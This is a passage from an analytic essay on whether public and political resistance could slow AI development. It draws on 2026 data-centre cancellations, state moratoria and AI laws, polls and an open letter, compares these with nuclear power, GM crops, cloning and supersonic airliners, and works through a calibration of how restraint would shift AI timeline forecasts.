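The share due to restraint is hard to estimate because a quieter aircraft would also have been smaller and less profitable. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, an Office of Technology Assessment report to Congress from around 1980, estimated that an economical and environmentally acceptable supersonic airliner could sell about 400 copies by 2010, assuming long routes over water. One approach is to assume that the overland ban reduced the market from 1,250 to 400 and that poor economics reduced it from 400 to 14. The ban then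 explains 25% of the shortfall on the logarithmic measure used for nuclear power.

Concorde's lost orders give a higher figure. Restraint explains 37% if airlines would otherwise have taken up all 74 options, and 15% if it only halved Concorde's sales. The share could be near 70% if Boeing would also have sold the 300 aircraft it needed to repay the government, but the Atlantic route gives little reason to expect sales on that scale. A range of 15–40% fits the evidence better.

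## Resistance to AI that can already be measured

Like the campaign against sonic booms, the most effective resistance to AI in 2026 came from people protecting the places where they live. Residents across the US have stopped data centres, the buildings that house the chips companies use to train and run AI. They worry mostly about electricity costs, water and land. A timeline model can use these cancellations because computing power is one of its inputs. Opinion polls, open letters and laws that make companies publish safety plans affect its forecast only if they eventually reduce computing power, money or research.

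### Blocked and cancelled data centres

Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs, counts American data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found roughly as many in the first three months of the year as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives a lower total for the next quarter. Heatmap Pro, a market intelligence service, counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the value of those cancelled projects at $260 billion or more for the first nine months. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a much smaller figure from a third tracker, Relae.

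| Period in 2026 | Tracker | Outcome counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | about $130 billion |
| April–June | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | – | about $130 billion |
| July–September | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap Pro's and Relae's totals for the same three months differ by a factor of two. One reason may be that only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, and Heatmap Pro thinks its total is too low. A few very large projects can also make up most of a quarter's total, so the drop between the first and second quarters doesn't show that opposition weakened.

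The upward trend since 2024 is clearer. Relae counted seven cancellations in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 a year later. Heatmap Pro found six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

### The share of new capacity

Those 25 projects would have used at least 4.7 GW. S&P Global expects American data centres to draw 82.3 GW from utilities in 2026, 18 GW (28%) more than in 2025. The capacity cancelled in 2025 equals about a quarter of that increase, or 6% of the 2026 total. The projects would have opened over several years, and some developers may have built elsewhere instead, so the loss in any one year was probably smaller.

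The 2026 totals are in dollars, and converting them to capacity is difficult because some announced prices include chips and others don't. $260 billion is 6.5 GW at an assumed $40 billion per gigawatt with chips, or about 22 GW at an assumed $12 billion per gigawatt for the building and its power equipment alone. Opposition could therefore have removed between a third of a year's growth and slightly more than a whole year's.

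Heatmap News compares the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. The first figure is about a third of the second, but these companies did not necessarily lose a third of their planned computing power, because construction spreads a project's cost over several years and developers propose far more than they build. In Texas, requests for new grid connections reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is more than five times what all American data centres draw. The industry loses nothing when a developer cancels a project that existed only as a request in this queue.

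Most U.S. data center projects planned for 2027 are already going ahead, and regulatory risk falls mainly on those planned for 2028 and later, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026). This year's cancellations will therefore barely affect the computing power available in 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher.

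### State and local moratoria

On 14 July 2026, a little over three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, New York became the first US state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state from issuing environmental permits for one year to sites that can use 50 megawatts or more (Linklaters, *New York Becomes First U.S. State*, 2026). Data centres had requested nearly 12 GW of connections to the state's grid. But New York had hardly any data centres to begin with, according to the headline of Izaguirre's *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (2026), so the order did little harm to local companies.

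Texas matters much more to the industry. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection, and no project could move forward until it was complete (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). BloombergNEF analysts warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). That is more than half of current American data-centre demand.

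Texas soon loosened its restrictions. In September the state's utility regulator dropped a non-refundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave projects more time to start drawing power, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). By 18 November environmental regulators were reviewing data-centre permits again, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The grid operator aimed to finish its audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). A pause of about four months may not delay the completion of a project that takes years.

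Local restrictions are more numerous and sometimes longer. By August more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, and one lasting until 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas. Neither place had received a proposal, so these restrictions did not immediately stop any projects. A September vote to pause new applications in Loudoun County, Virginia, is more significant because the state is the world's largest data-centre market.

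### Opposition, power and equipment

A data centre can be late for several reasons at once. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate found that 140 data centres, with 16 GW of demand, were due to open that year. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline expected 30% to 50% of them to slip because of power constraints, community opposition and equipment shortages. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that up to 11 GW showed no signs of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline made its forecast before New York or Texas acted, so a forecaster who attributed all of 2026's delays to moratoria would overstate their effect, because many of those delays were already likely.

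Equipment shortages can also hide the effect of opposition. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* gives waiting times of 128 to 144 weeks (about two and a half years) for power transformers. If a developer orders a transformer and a one-year moratorium then begins, the moratorium may end before the transformer arrives. The moratorium adds a full year only if the developer won't order equipment without a permit. Adding the two delays would therefore overstate the effect. Once transformers become easier to buy, the same moratorium will delay projects for longer.

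Relae's data separate the causes of cancellation better than most datasets do. Of the 16 cancelled projects in its third-quarter count, local governments formally rejected seven and stopped four through zoning bans, so they clearly caused 11 of the cancellations, or 69%. Developers withdrew the other five. The cause of those withdrawals is less certain, because a developer may blame the neighbours for a project that had already lost its investors or its grid connection.

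The Texas audit is harder to classify. The grid operator had already planned to audit several data centres before Abbott changed the timetable and added requirements (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because nobody could tell which of the 474 GW was real.

Even when opposition is clearly the reason a data centre was cancelled, the opponents' main aim is rarely to slow AI. Fortune (2026) quotes a resident who complained that electricity consumers, not the developer, pay for new infrastructure. A developer might satisfy her by paying for its own power supply, though on-site gas turbines can provoke new objections. Opponents who wanted to slow AI would have no reason to accept such a deal. A model that counts every cancelled data centre as evidence of public alarm about AI will therefore overestimate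 how long the resistance would last if companies paid their neighbours more.

### Laws that require disclosure

None of the main American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, limits how much computing power a company may use or how capable its models may become. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according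 to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. A company can meet all these commitments without slowing the growth of its training runs.

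Procedural rules can slow a technology. The Calvert Cliffs ruling slowed American reactors because they needed a licence, which a regulator could withhold. The state AI laws do not require a licence, so they are more likely to affect a timeline indirectly, for instance if a published incident report frightens legislators into passing a stricter law.

The legislators who led the drafting of three state frontier laws evidently want more than disclosure. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on AI companies to agree on a framework for pacing development and described coordinated pacing measures as "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe. They asked the companies to adopt the framework themselves, so the statement adds no legal limit.

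### Limits on releasing models

Restrictions on release in 2026 made some of Anthropic's models unavailable for weeks and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Such limits can slow development by reducing revenue. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that companies recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. He adds that nobody will build $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies the government permits.

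Ball's first point depends on whether a company's rivals also have to wait. If a model earns most of its revenue in six months, a three-week delay takes away about an eighth of that period, but only if rivals keep releasing models. If every company waits three weeks, customers can't switch to a rival's newer model, and most of the revenue arrives later. His second point concerns lasting restrictions on who may buy, which would shrink the market for every company and could slow spending for years. The restrictions of 2026 were too short to test this point.

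### Polls and ballots

In a June 2026 Heatmap Pro poll, about seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre near their home. Industrial Info's *Texas Governor Pauses New Data Centers, Mirroring Growing U.S. Skepticism* (2026) reports that national opposition had nearly doubled in a year, and cites a June poll for the Texas Politics Project in which a majority of Texans opposed construction in their own community. These polls were about nearby construction, and someone who opposes that may still use AI every day or want the data centre built in the next county.

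Answers to questions about AI development depend on the conditions in the question. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The institute's own polling found 64% agreement and 5% support for the status quo. But a prohibition until superintelligence is safe appeals both to people who expect proof of safety next year and to people who never expect it, so the result is weak evidence of how many would accept a ten-year pause that made their own AI tools worse.

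Actual votes are stronger evidence, at least about data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. They approved five full bans and twelve partial ones. The places that held these votes were probably unusually hostile to data centres, because people seldom organise a ballot measure about something their neighbours don't mind. *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (Heatmap News, 2026) found that the issue probably didn't change many votes for candidates, so legislators elsewhere may conclude that they can safely ignore it.

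### The Pacing the Frontier letter and the November lawsuit

AI company employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. The letter asks for technical and political tools that would make a pause possible, and says that no company or country can easily slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* emphasises that the letter doesn't call for a pause.

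The letter is unusual because the people whose work it might slow down signed it. The nuclear industry and Concorde's makers produced nothing similar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House and that his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The industry's support could make agreement easier, since a government would face less opposition. It could also commit the companies to very little, since each can sincerely support a coordinated slowdown while continuing at full speed until someone else arranges one.

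On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. A complete win would affect a timeline more than all the data-centre bans together. But a judge would first have to decide that developing a frontier model is itself an unfair business practice. That is a much larger step than the Calvert Cliffs judges took, since they only had to enforce a review that an existing environmental law required.

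### From support to binding rules

Opposition to data centres turns into binding rules quickly because local governments already control land use. A council can stop a project by refusing permission at its next meeting. European governments had similar power over GM crops.

State legislatures have been slower. McGuireWoods reports that legislators introduced more than 200 data-centre bills in 2025 and that over 40 became law, but these covered taxes, energy and environmental standards as well as siting. By August 2026 legislators had proposed moratoria in at least 15 states. Maine's legislature passed one that never took effect. The governors of New York and Texas imposed pauses by order, which is easier to withdraw than a law. Several leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium in November, according to the planning site Planetizen.

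Support for slowing AI development itself has not yet produced a cap anywhere in the US. The 64% reported by the Future of Life Institute is close to the share who oppose a data centre nearby, so popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. Local officials can't refuse permission for a training run, so supporters need a new law from a government that also worries about falling behind China.

### How large a slowdown the data could reveal

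The figures for late 2026 show no slowdown in AI that anyone can attribute to resistance. American data centres are drawing more power, and Epoch AI still estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year. METR's time horizons are doubling about twice as fast as they did earlier. Introl reports the first fall in American data-centre construction since 2020, but blames it mainly on shortages of equipment, power and workers.

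Opposition could still be having a moderate effect. Suppose it had prevented a tenth of the new data-centre capacity due in 2026. Without that opposition, power demand would have grown by 31% instead of 28%, and no forecast is accurate enough to distinguish the two. If opposition had prevented half of the new capacity, the figure without opposition would have been 56%. A loss that large should have other visible effects, such as warehouses full of chips that companies can't plug in.

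Even a clear loss in construction might not have a visible effect on AI capabilities. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a company that suddenly lost 6% of it would return to its old level in about two weeks, and one that lost half would need about five months. A company can also protect its training runs by giving customers less computing power, in which case a shortage would first show up as higher prices.

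A lasting fall in the growth rate matters more, but it is hard to detect early. The measurement error that ErnestScribbler found in METR's doubling time would hide a slowdown of less than about 10%. If time horizons follow compute, growth in training compute would have to fall from fivefold a year to below about 4.3-fold, and stay there through several model releases, for the slowdown to be detectable. In practice the slowdown would have to be larger, because new training methods have recently changed the doubling time by far more than 10%.

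Data-centre openings will show whether opposition is slowing AI earlier than capabilities will. If opposition is reducing capacity, places with bans should fall further behind their building plans than places with the same transformer shortages but no bans. National capacity growth should also slow, unless developers are moving to counties more willing to accept data centres. Most projects due in 2027 are already under way, so the comparison will not be very informative before 2028.

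## What the cases imply for model parameters

To add restraint to a timeline model, a forecaster needs to estimate the probability that it begins, the delay before it takes effect, how long it lasts, and how much development continues outside its reach. The histories of nuclear reactors, GM crops, cloning and supersonic airliners provide numbers for the last three but not for the probability, because restraint took hold in all four cases.

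### The four cases side by side

The response lags below run from first commercial use for reactors and GM crops, and from first demonstration for cloning and airliners.

| Technology | Response lag | Outcome against expectation | Duration | Reach | Share due to restraint | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | 7 years to a blocked plant, 13 to a national licensing halt | 7–12% of the 1972 forecast | 30–35 years without a construction start, depending on what counts as a start | Five places have stopped generating, over 30 countries continue | 5–50% | New policies since 2025, little Western construction |
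| GM maize, EU | 2.5 years | 1–2% of the American or Spanish share | 28 years so far | EU fields only, imports continue | 80–94% | Partial from 2028 |
| Human reproductive cloning | 9 days to a US funding ban, under a year to new criminal laws | No verified births, no usable forecast | Nearly 30 years so far | Laws in about a quarter of countries, norms in more | Probably under 30% | None |
| Supersonic airliners | 4 years | 1% of the 1967 forecast | 53 years so far | Land in the US and several other countries, not oceans | 15–40% | US rules due in 2027 |

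The response lag helps estimate the waiting time before restraint takes effect. It isn't directly comparable with Guest's estimate of the wait for a treaty, because he counts only from when policymakers are alarmed. The duration of restraint helps estimate the length of the delay, and its reach helps estimate leakage.

The shortfall and the share of it due to restraint should be used together, because a technical model already includes some of the obstacles that held back reactors and Concorde, such as cost and weak demand. Attributing the whole shortfall to restraint would count those obstacles twice.

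What happens after restraint is reversed is relevant to overhang, though none of the four technologies has caught up quickly. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa suggests this is because limits on deployment also slow development, since builders cut costs mainly by building. Western reactor companies lost suppliers and skilled workers during the lull in construction. AI companies under a cap on training might lose much less, since they could keep buying chips to serve customers and later use those chips for training.

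### What the shortfalls would mean for computing power

Multiplying each logarithmic shortfall by restraint's share of it gives the reduction in output due to restraint alone. The last column below applies the same one-off reduction to effective compute that grows by 1.19 orders of magnitude a year, the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures and threefold annual software progress.

| Case | Restraint divided output by | Equivalent delay in AI |
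|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | 1.1–2.9 | 2 weeks to 5 months |
| Supersonic airliners | 2–6 | 3–8 months |
| GM maize, EU | 50–97 | 17–20 months |

A separate figure supports the upper end for reactors. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity in 2000, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. That was 2.8 times the actual share of about 20%. Because these are shares of total electricity, slower growth in demand can't explain much of the gap.

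The same case can therefore justify very different delays. European restraint on GM maize has lasted 28 years, but cutting effective compute by the same proportion would delay AI developers by less than two years. The length of the delay depends on how the restriction works. Blocking data centres or taxing chips lowers the level of computing power, and growth then makes up the loss. A cap that freezes computing power delays the milestone for as long as the cap lasts, although better algorithms can shorten the delay.

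### Selection and the missing denominator

Counting only the technologies that societies held back does not show how often they do so. A larger collection, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, has the same problem. It looks for situations in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. It excludes technologies that people tried but failed to stop.

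The resulting catalogue has three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts lists another 11 as plausible but uninvestigated, among them airships, fracking, human genetic engineering and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. That gives a numerator of at most 14. The answer then depends almost entirely on the denominator. Suppose 14 technologies met lasting restraint within 30 years of becoming practical:

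| Technologies that could have met restraint | Share that did | Implied hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 47% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% |

The three denominators are invented. A fair one would include technologies that were both valuable and frightening, whether or not anyone managed to restrain them. It would exclude ballpoint pens and solar panels, as Jeffrey Heninger remarks in *Muddling Along*. He concedes that most technologies face no ban, but thinks that frightening ones often do and that the bans sometimes work. Nobody has yet compiled the full list, so the evidence doesn't support estimates much more precise than "often" and "sometimes".

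The probability of restraint and the length of the delay also depend on what counts as restraint. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the US strictly regulates drugs, housing, accounting, childcare and dozens of other industries, and that every state requires a licensing exam for hairdressers. If rules like these count, restraint is almost certain, but the typical delay is short. Restraint is unlikely if only a near-total halt counts, though the delay is then decades long. A forecaster who takes the probability from the broad definition and the length from the narrow one will greatly overstate the effect of restraint.

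Selection also biases estimates of the delay upward, since cases of restraint become famous partly because they last. The 17-month halt in American reactor licensing and the roughly four-month pause on Texas data centres would not appear in a catalogue of technologies not pursued. Heninger writes that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years, but short pauses rarely enter the record he is describing. The long durations in the first table are therefore better read as durations of entrenched restraint than as typical ones.

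The numerator shrinks further because four of the catalogue's 14 entries, including nuclear power and GM crops, apply only to some countries. In a forecast of when AI first reaches a milestone anywhere, a local refusal counts only if the countries that refuse would otherwise have reached the milestone first.

### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

A fair list of cases would include failures, such as Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad. Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting key machines. Erdil and Besiroglu, citing a 1977 study by Jeremy, report that workers, machines and blueprints often left the country anyway between the 1780s and the 1840s. By then the policy looked futile, and the government repealed it.

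They chose this example for its scale. Very few past technologies could have raised output tenfold, and the machines of the Industrial Revolution come closer than reactors or airliners. They conclude that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology.

Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery is good evidence about leakage, but weaker evidence about whether a society can hold back its own inventors, because British factories used the machines freely and the law tried only to stop foreigners from copying them. Heninger thinks copying is much harder to prevent than invention, because a copier already has a working design and knows it is profitable. On that view, the closest modern parallel is American export control on AI chips, not a cap on training runs. Even a leaky ban may delay the spread of a technology. A five-year delay would hardly show in a 60-year history of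 textile machinery, but it is longer than the period many current AI forecasts cover.

Restraint failed in a different way with Soviet biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against developing them but secretly continued its programme for years, so a count of successes based on the list of signatories would have wrongly included it.

### Nuclear energy or nuclear arms control

Erdil and Besiroglu think AI regulation will resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. They expect this because they think AI, like nuclear weapons but unlike nuclear energy, promises an overwhelming military advantage, and because its economic value is far greater. Countries agree on limits to nuclear weapons, but the limits are imperfect and more countries have acquired the weapons.

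The choice between the arms control and nuclear energy comparisons matters for a timeline model. Arms control began after the first bombs existed, so it restricted who had them and how they improved but did not delay the first one. If AI follows that pattern, restraint will hardly change the date of the first dangerous system and will affect only how fast others follow. If AI instead follows the pattern of nuclear energy, restraint could begin while the technology is still spreading and reduce its final scale.

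Heninger finds the arms record more encouraging. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, and by his count only the US and France developed theirs independently. The largest nuclear explosion was in 1961, and he thinks test bans probably helped stop weapons from becoming more powerful. If so, the bans are a useful precedent for limiting the most capable AI, although the countries that agreed to them already had all the destructive power they could use.

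**Value forgone.** Erdil and Besiroglu have the stronger case on value, although societies have sometimes given up a great deal. Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year in avoided climate damage, and researchers have barely tested it. But world output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so a tenfold rise would be worth about a hundred times the top of that range. Korzekwa also acknowledges that the benefits in his cases were spread so widely that it is unclear whether anyone was strongly tempted, and he expects companies to capture AI's value more easily. Heninger replies that policymakers don't know what AI will deliver, only what people are promising, and people made promises about nuclear power too. That reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, as Lifland and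 colleagues note.

**Number of capable actors.** Several stages of the chip supply chain depend on one or two companies, which Heninger and Barnett both count in favour of restraint. But the few capable actors are rivals. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that rivalry does not make a race inevitable. Suppose extinction risk is 50% if one country rushes to superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country whose rival is racing has reason to race. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so holding back can be the better choice for both. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Cooperation is easier to achieve here than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. It still fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, which Carlsmith regards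 as a serious possibility.

**Visibility of inputs.** Data centres, like nuclear reactors, are large and easy to find, but their use is harder to verify. Korzekwa points out that an inspector can tell a reactor from an office block, but may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. Algorithms are even harder to observe, which makes the Soviet weapons laboratories a closer parallel than reactors. Carlsmith thinks governments could monitor computing power well enough for a pause of a few years. But to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms, they would need surveillance so intrusive that it would itself be dangerous.

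Barnett's example of a quick response is the 2020 pandemic, when governments confined more than half the world's population to their homes within months. Those restrictions faded within a couple of years almost everywhere, though he guessed that limits on making a particular technology would last longer. They might because, as Korzekwa explains, a regulator who approves something harmful gets blamed, while one who blocks something useful rarely does. But this incentive preserves existing rules and doesn't help anyone write new ones before a deadline. Korzekwa adds that a few extra reactors pose only a little extra danger, whereas a single powerful AI might threaten everyone. Restraint as effective as that on nuclear power could therefore still come too late or leave one developer free to build such an AI.

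Heninger's favourite precedent, American nuclear power, is also less clear than he suggests. He attributes the collapse of reactor construction to ever-stricter regulation, and Korzekwa credits safety oversight with a tenfold rise in building costs. But Gielecki and Hewlett's figures show costs rising about 3.4-fold in the decade when most of the damage to the industry occurred, with regulation as only one cause. Weak demand for electricity also made it easy for Americans to give up new reactors, whereas demand for AI is growing quickly.

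Carlsmith's own estimate fits this mixed evidence best. He thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades, mainly because algorithms would keep improving. He calculates that if better algorithms halve the computation needed every eight months, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in just over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the same two developers would need about 15 and 31 months. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, while AI that does research would speed it up.

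### A worked calibration

Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder is a convenient starting point because it excludes deliberate slowdowns, so restraint can be added without counting it twice. A lognormal curve starting in mid-August 2026, with a median of 1.21 years and a log-scale spread of 0.88, closely fits the three percentiles that Lifland and colleagues published.

The restraint inputs below are illustrative.

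| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that binding restraint begins | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Length of delay without leakage | 1 year | 5 years | 30 years |
| Leakage (share of the delay that outsiders cancel) | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The low hazard matches the most generous denominator for AI Impacts' catalogue, and the other two are guesses that assume AI alarms people more than most technologies did. For the length of a pause, one year is roughly what the AI Futures Project thinks the US could gain by acting alone, five years is a generous reading of Carlsmith's "few years", and 30 years is close to the shorter durations in the four cases. Carlsmith's catch-up times suggest the leakage values. During a five-year pause, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would cancel a little over half the delay, and one with a hundredth would cancel about a tenth.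 Europe's refusal of GM crops justifies the high leakage value, since it reduced the area planted with them worldwide by only about 4%.

With the middle values, the net delay is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5 years. It applies only if restraint begins before the milestone. By time $t$ the chance that it has begun is $1-e^{-0.1t}$, and averaging this over the fitted curve gives 15%. The mean date therefore moves by

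$$0.15 \times 2.5 \approx 0.38 \text{ years}$$

or four and a half months.

The median moves less, shifting about five weeks later. Half the original probability has accumulated by November 2027, and only about 3 percentage points of it belong to cases where restraint came first. Those cases now arrive years later, so the new median is the date by which other cases have replaced the missing 3 points.

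Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Inputs | Median moves by | Mean moves by |
|---|---|---|
| All middle values | 5 weeks | 4.5 months |
| Hazard 2% | 1 week | 1 month |
| Hazard 30% | 5 months | 10.5 months |
| Delay 1 year | 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Delay 30 years | 5 weeks | 2.3 years |
| Leakage 90% | 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Leakage 10% | 5 weeks | 8 months |
| Everything set for least delay | 1 day | 1 day |
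| Everything set for most delay | 5 months | 9.5 years |

The hazard matters most for the median, since lengthening a net delay beyond a year or two doesn't change the median any further. The length of the delay matters most for the mean. The four histories provide evidence about the length of delays but not about the hazard, so they are more useful for estimating the mean than the median, which is the number most forecasters publish.

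These rankings depend partly on the range assumed for each input. For a forecaster who was sure the hazard lay between 8% and 12%, its exact value would hardly matter. The calculation also treats the three inputs as independent, although an international agreement would probably take longer to begin, last longer and leak less than a national law.

For the median, the technical forecast matters more than any of the three. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its median is late 2032. Stretching Kokotajlo's curve to match that median, while keeping the middle values for restraint, raises the chance that restraint comes first from 15% to 49%. Restraint then moves the median by 15 months instead of five weeks, and the mean also moves by 15 months. The two forecasts are for different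 milestones, so this comparison doesn't show which is right.

### Response lags and the time left

The calibration assumes that restraint binds as soon as it begins, which makes restraint look more effective than it would with a delay. The next table instead assumes that an event in August 2026 had already persuaded governments to act, and that their rule then took as long to come into effect as in the earlier cases. It gives the chance that the milestone had not arrived by the time the rule took effect.

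| Response lag | Precedent | Kokotajlo's curve | Curve with a late-2032 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | US funding ban on cloning | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2.5 years | EU moratorium on GM crops | 20% | 85% |
| 4 years | US ban on supersonic flight | 9% | 69% |
| 7 years | First blocked American reactor | 2% | 45% |
| 13 years | National reactor licensing halt | 0.3% | 20% |

Suppose the alarming event is still to come, has a 10% chance of happening each year, and is followed by restraint four years later. The chance that restraint comes first on Kokotajlo's curve then drops from 15% to under 2%. The mean then moves by about two weeks.

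The lags could also be counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On that count, the GM crop lag ended in 2025 and the supersonic lag has just ended, but the US has not imposed a binding limit on AI capability. The seven-year lag would end in November 2029, well after the 2027 date that Lifland and colleagues now give for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Mowshowitz is less confident of that date, but would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down.

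The fastest restrictions, on cloning and GM crops, used powers that officials already held, while opponents of American reactors and airliners first had to win lawsuits or persuade Congress. If a forecast puts the milestone only one or two years away, the relevant hazard is therefore the chance that officials use existing powers, such as control over permits, exports and government contracts. A new treaty would almost always come after the milestone on the faster curve, though it could matter a great deal on the slower one.
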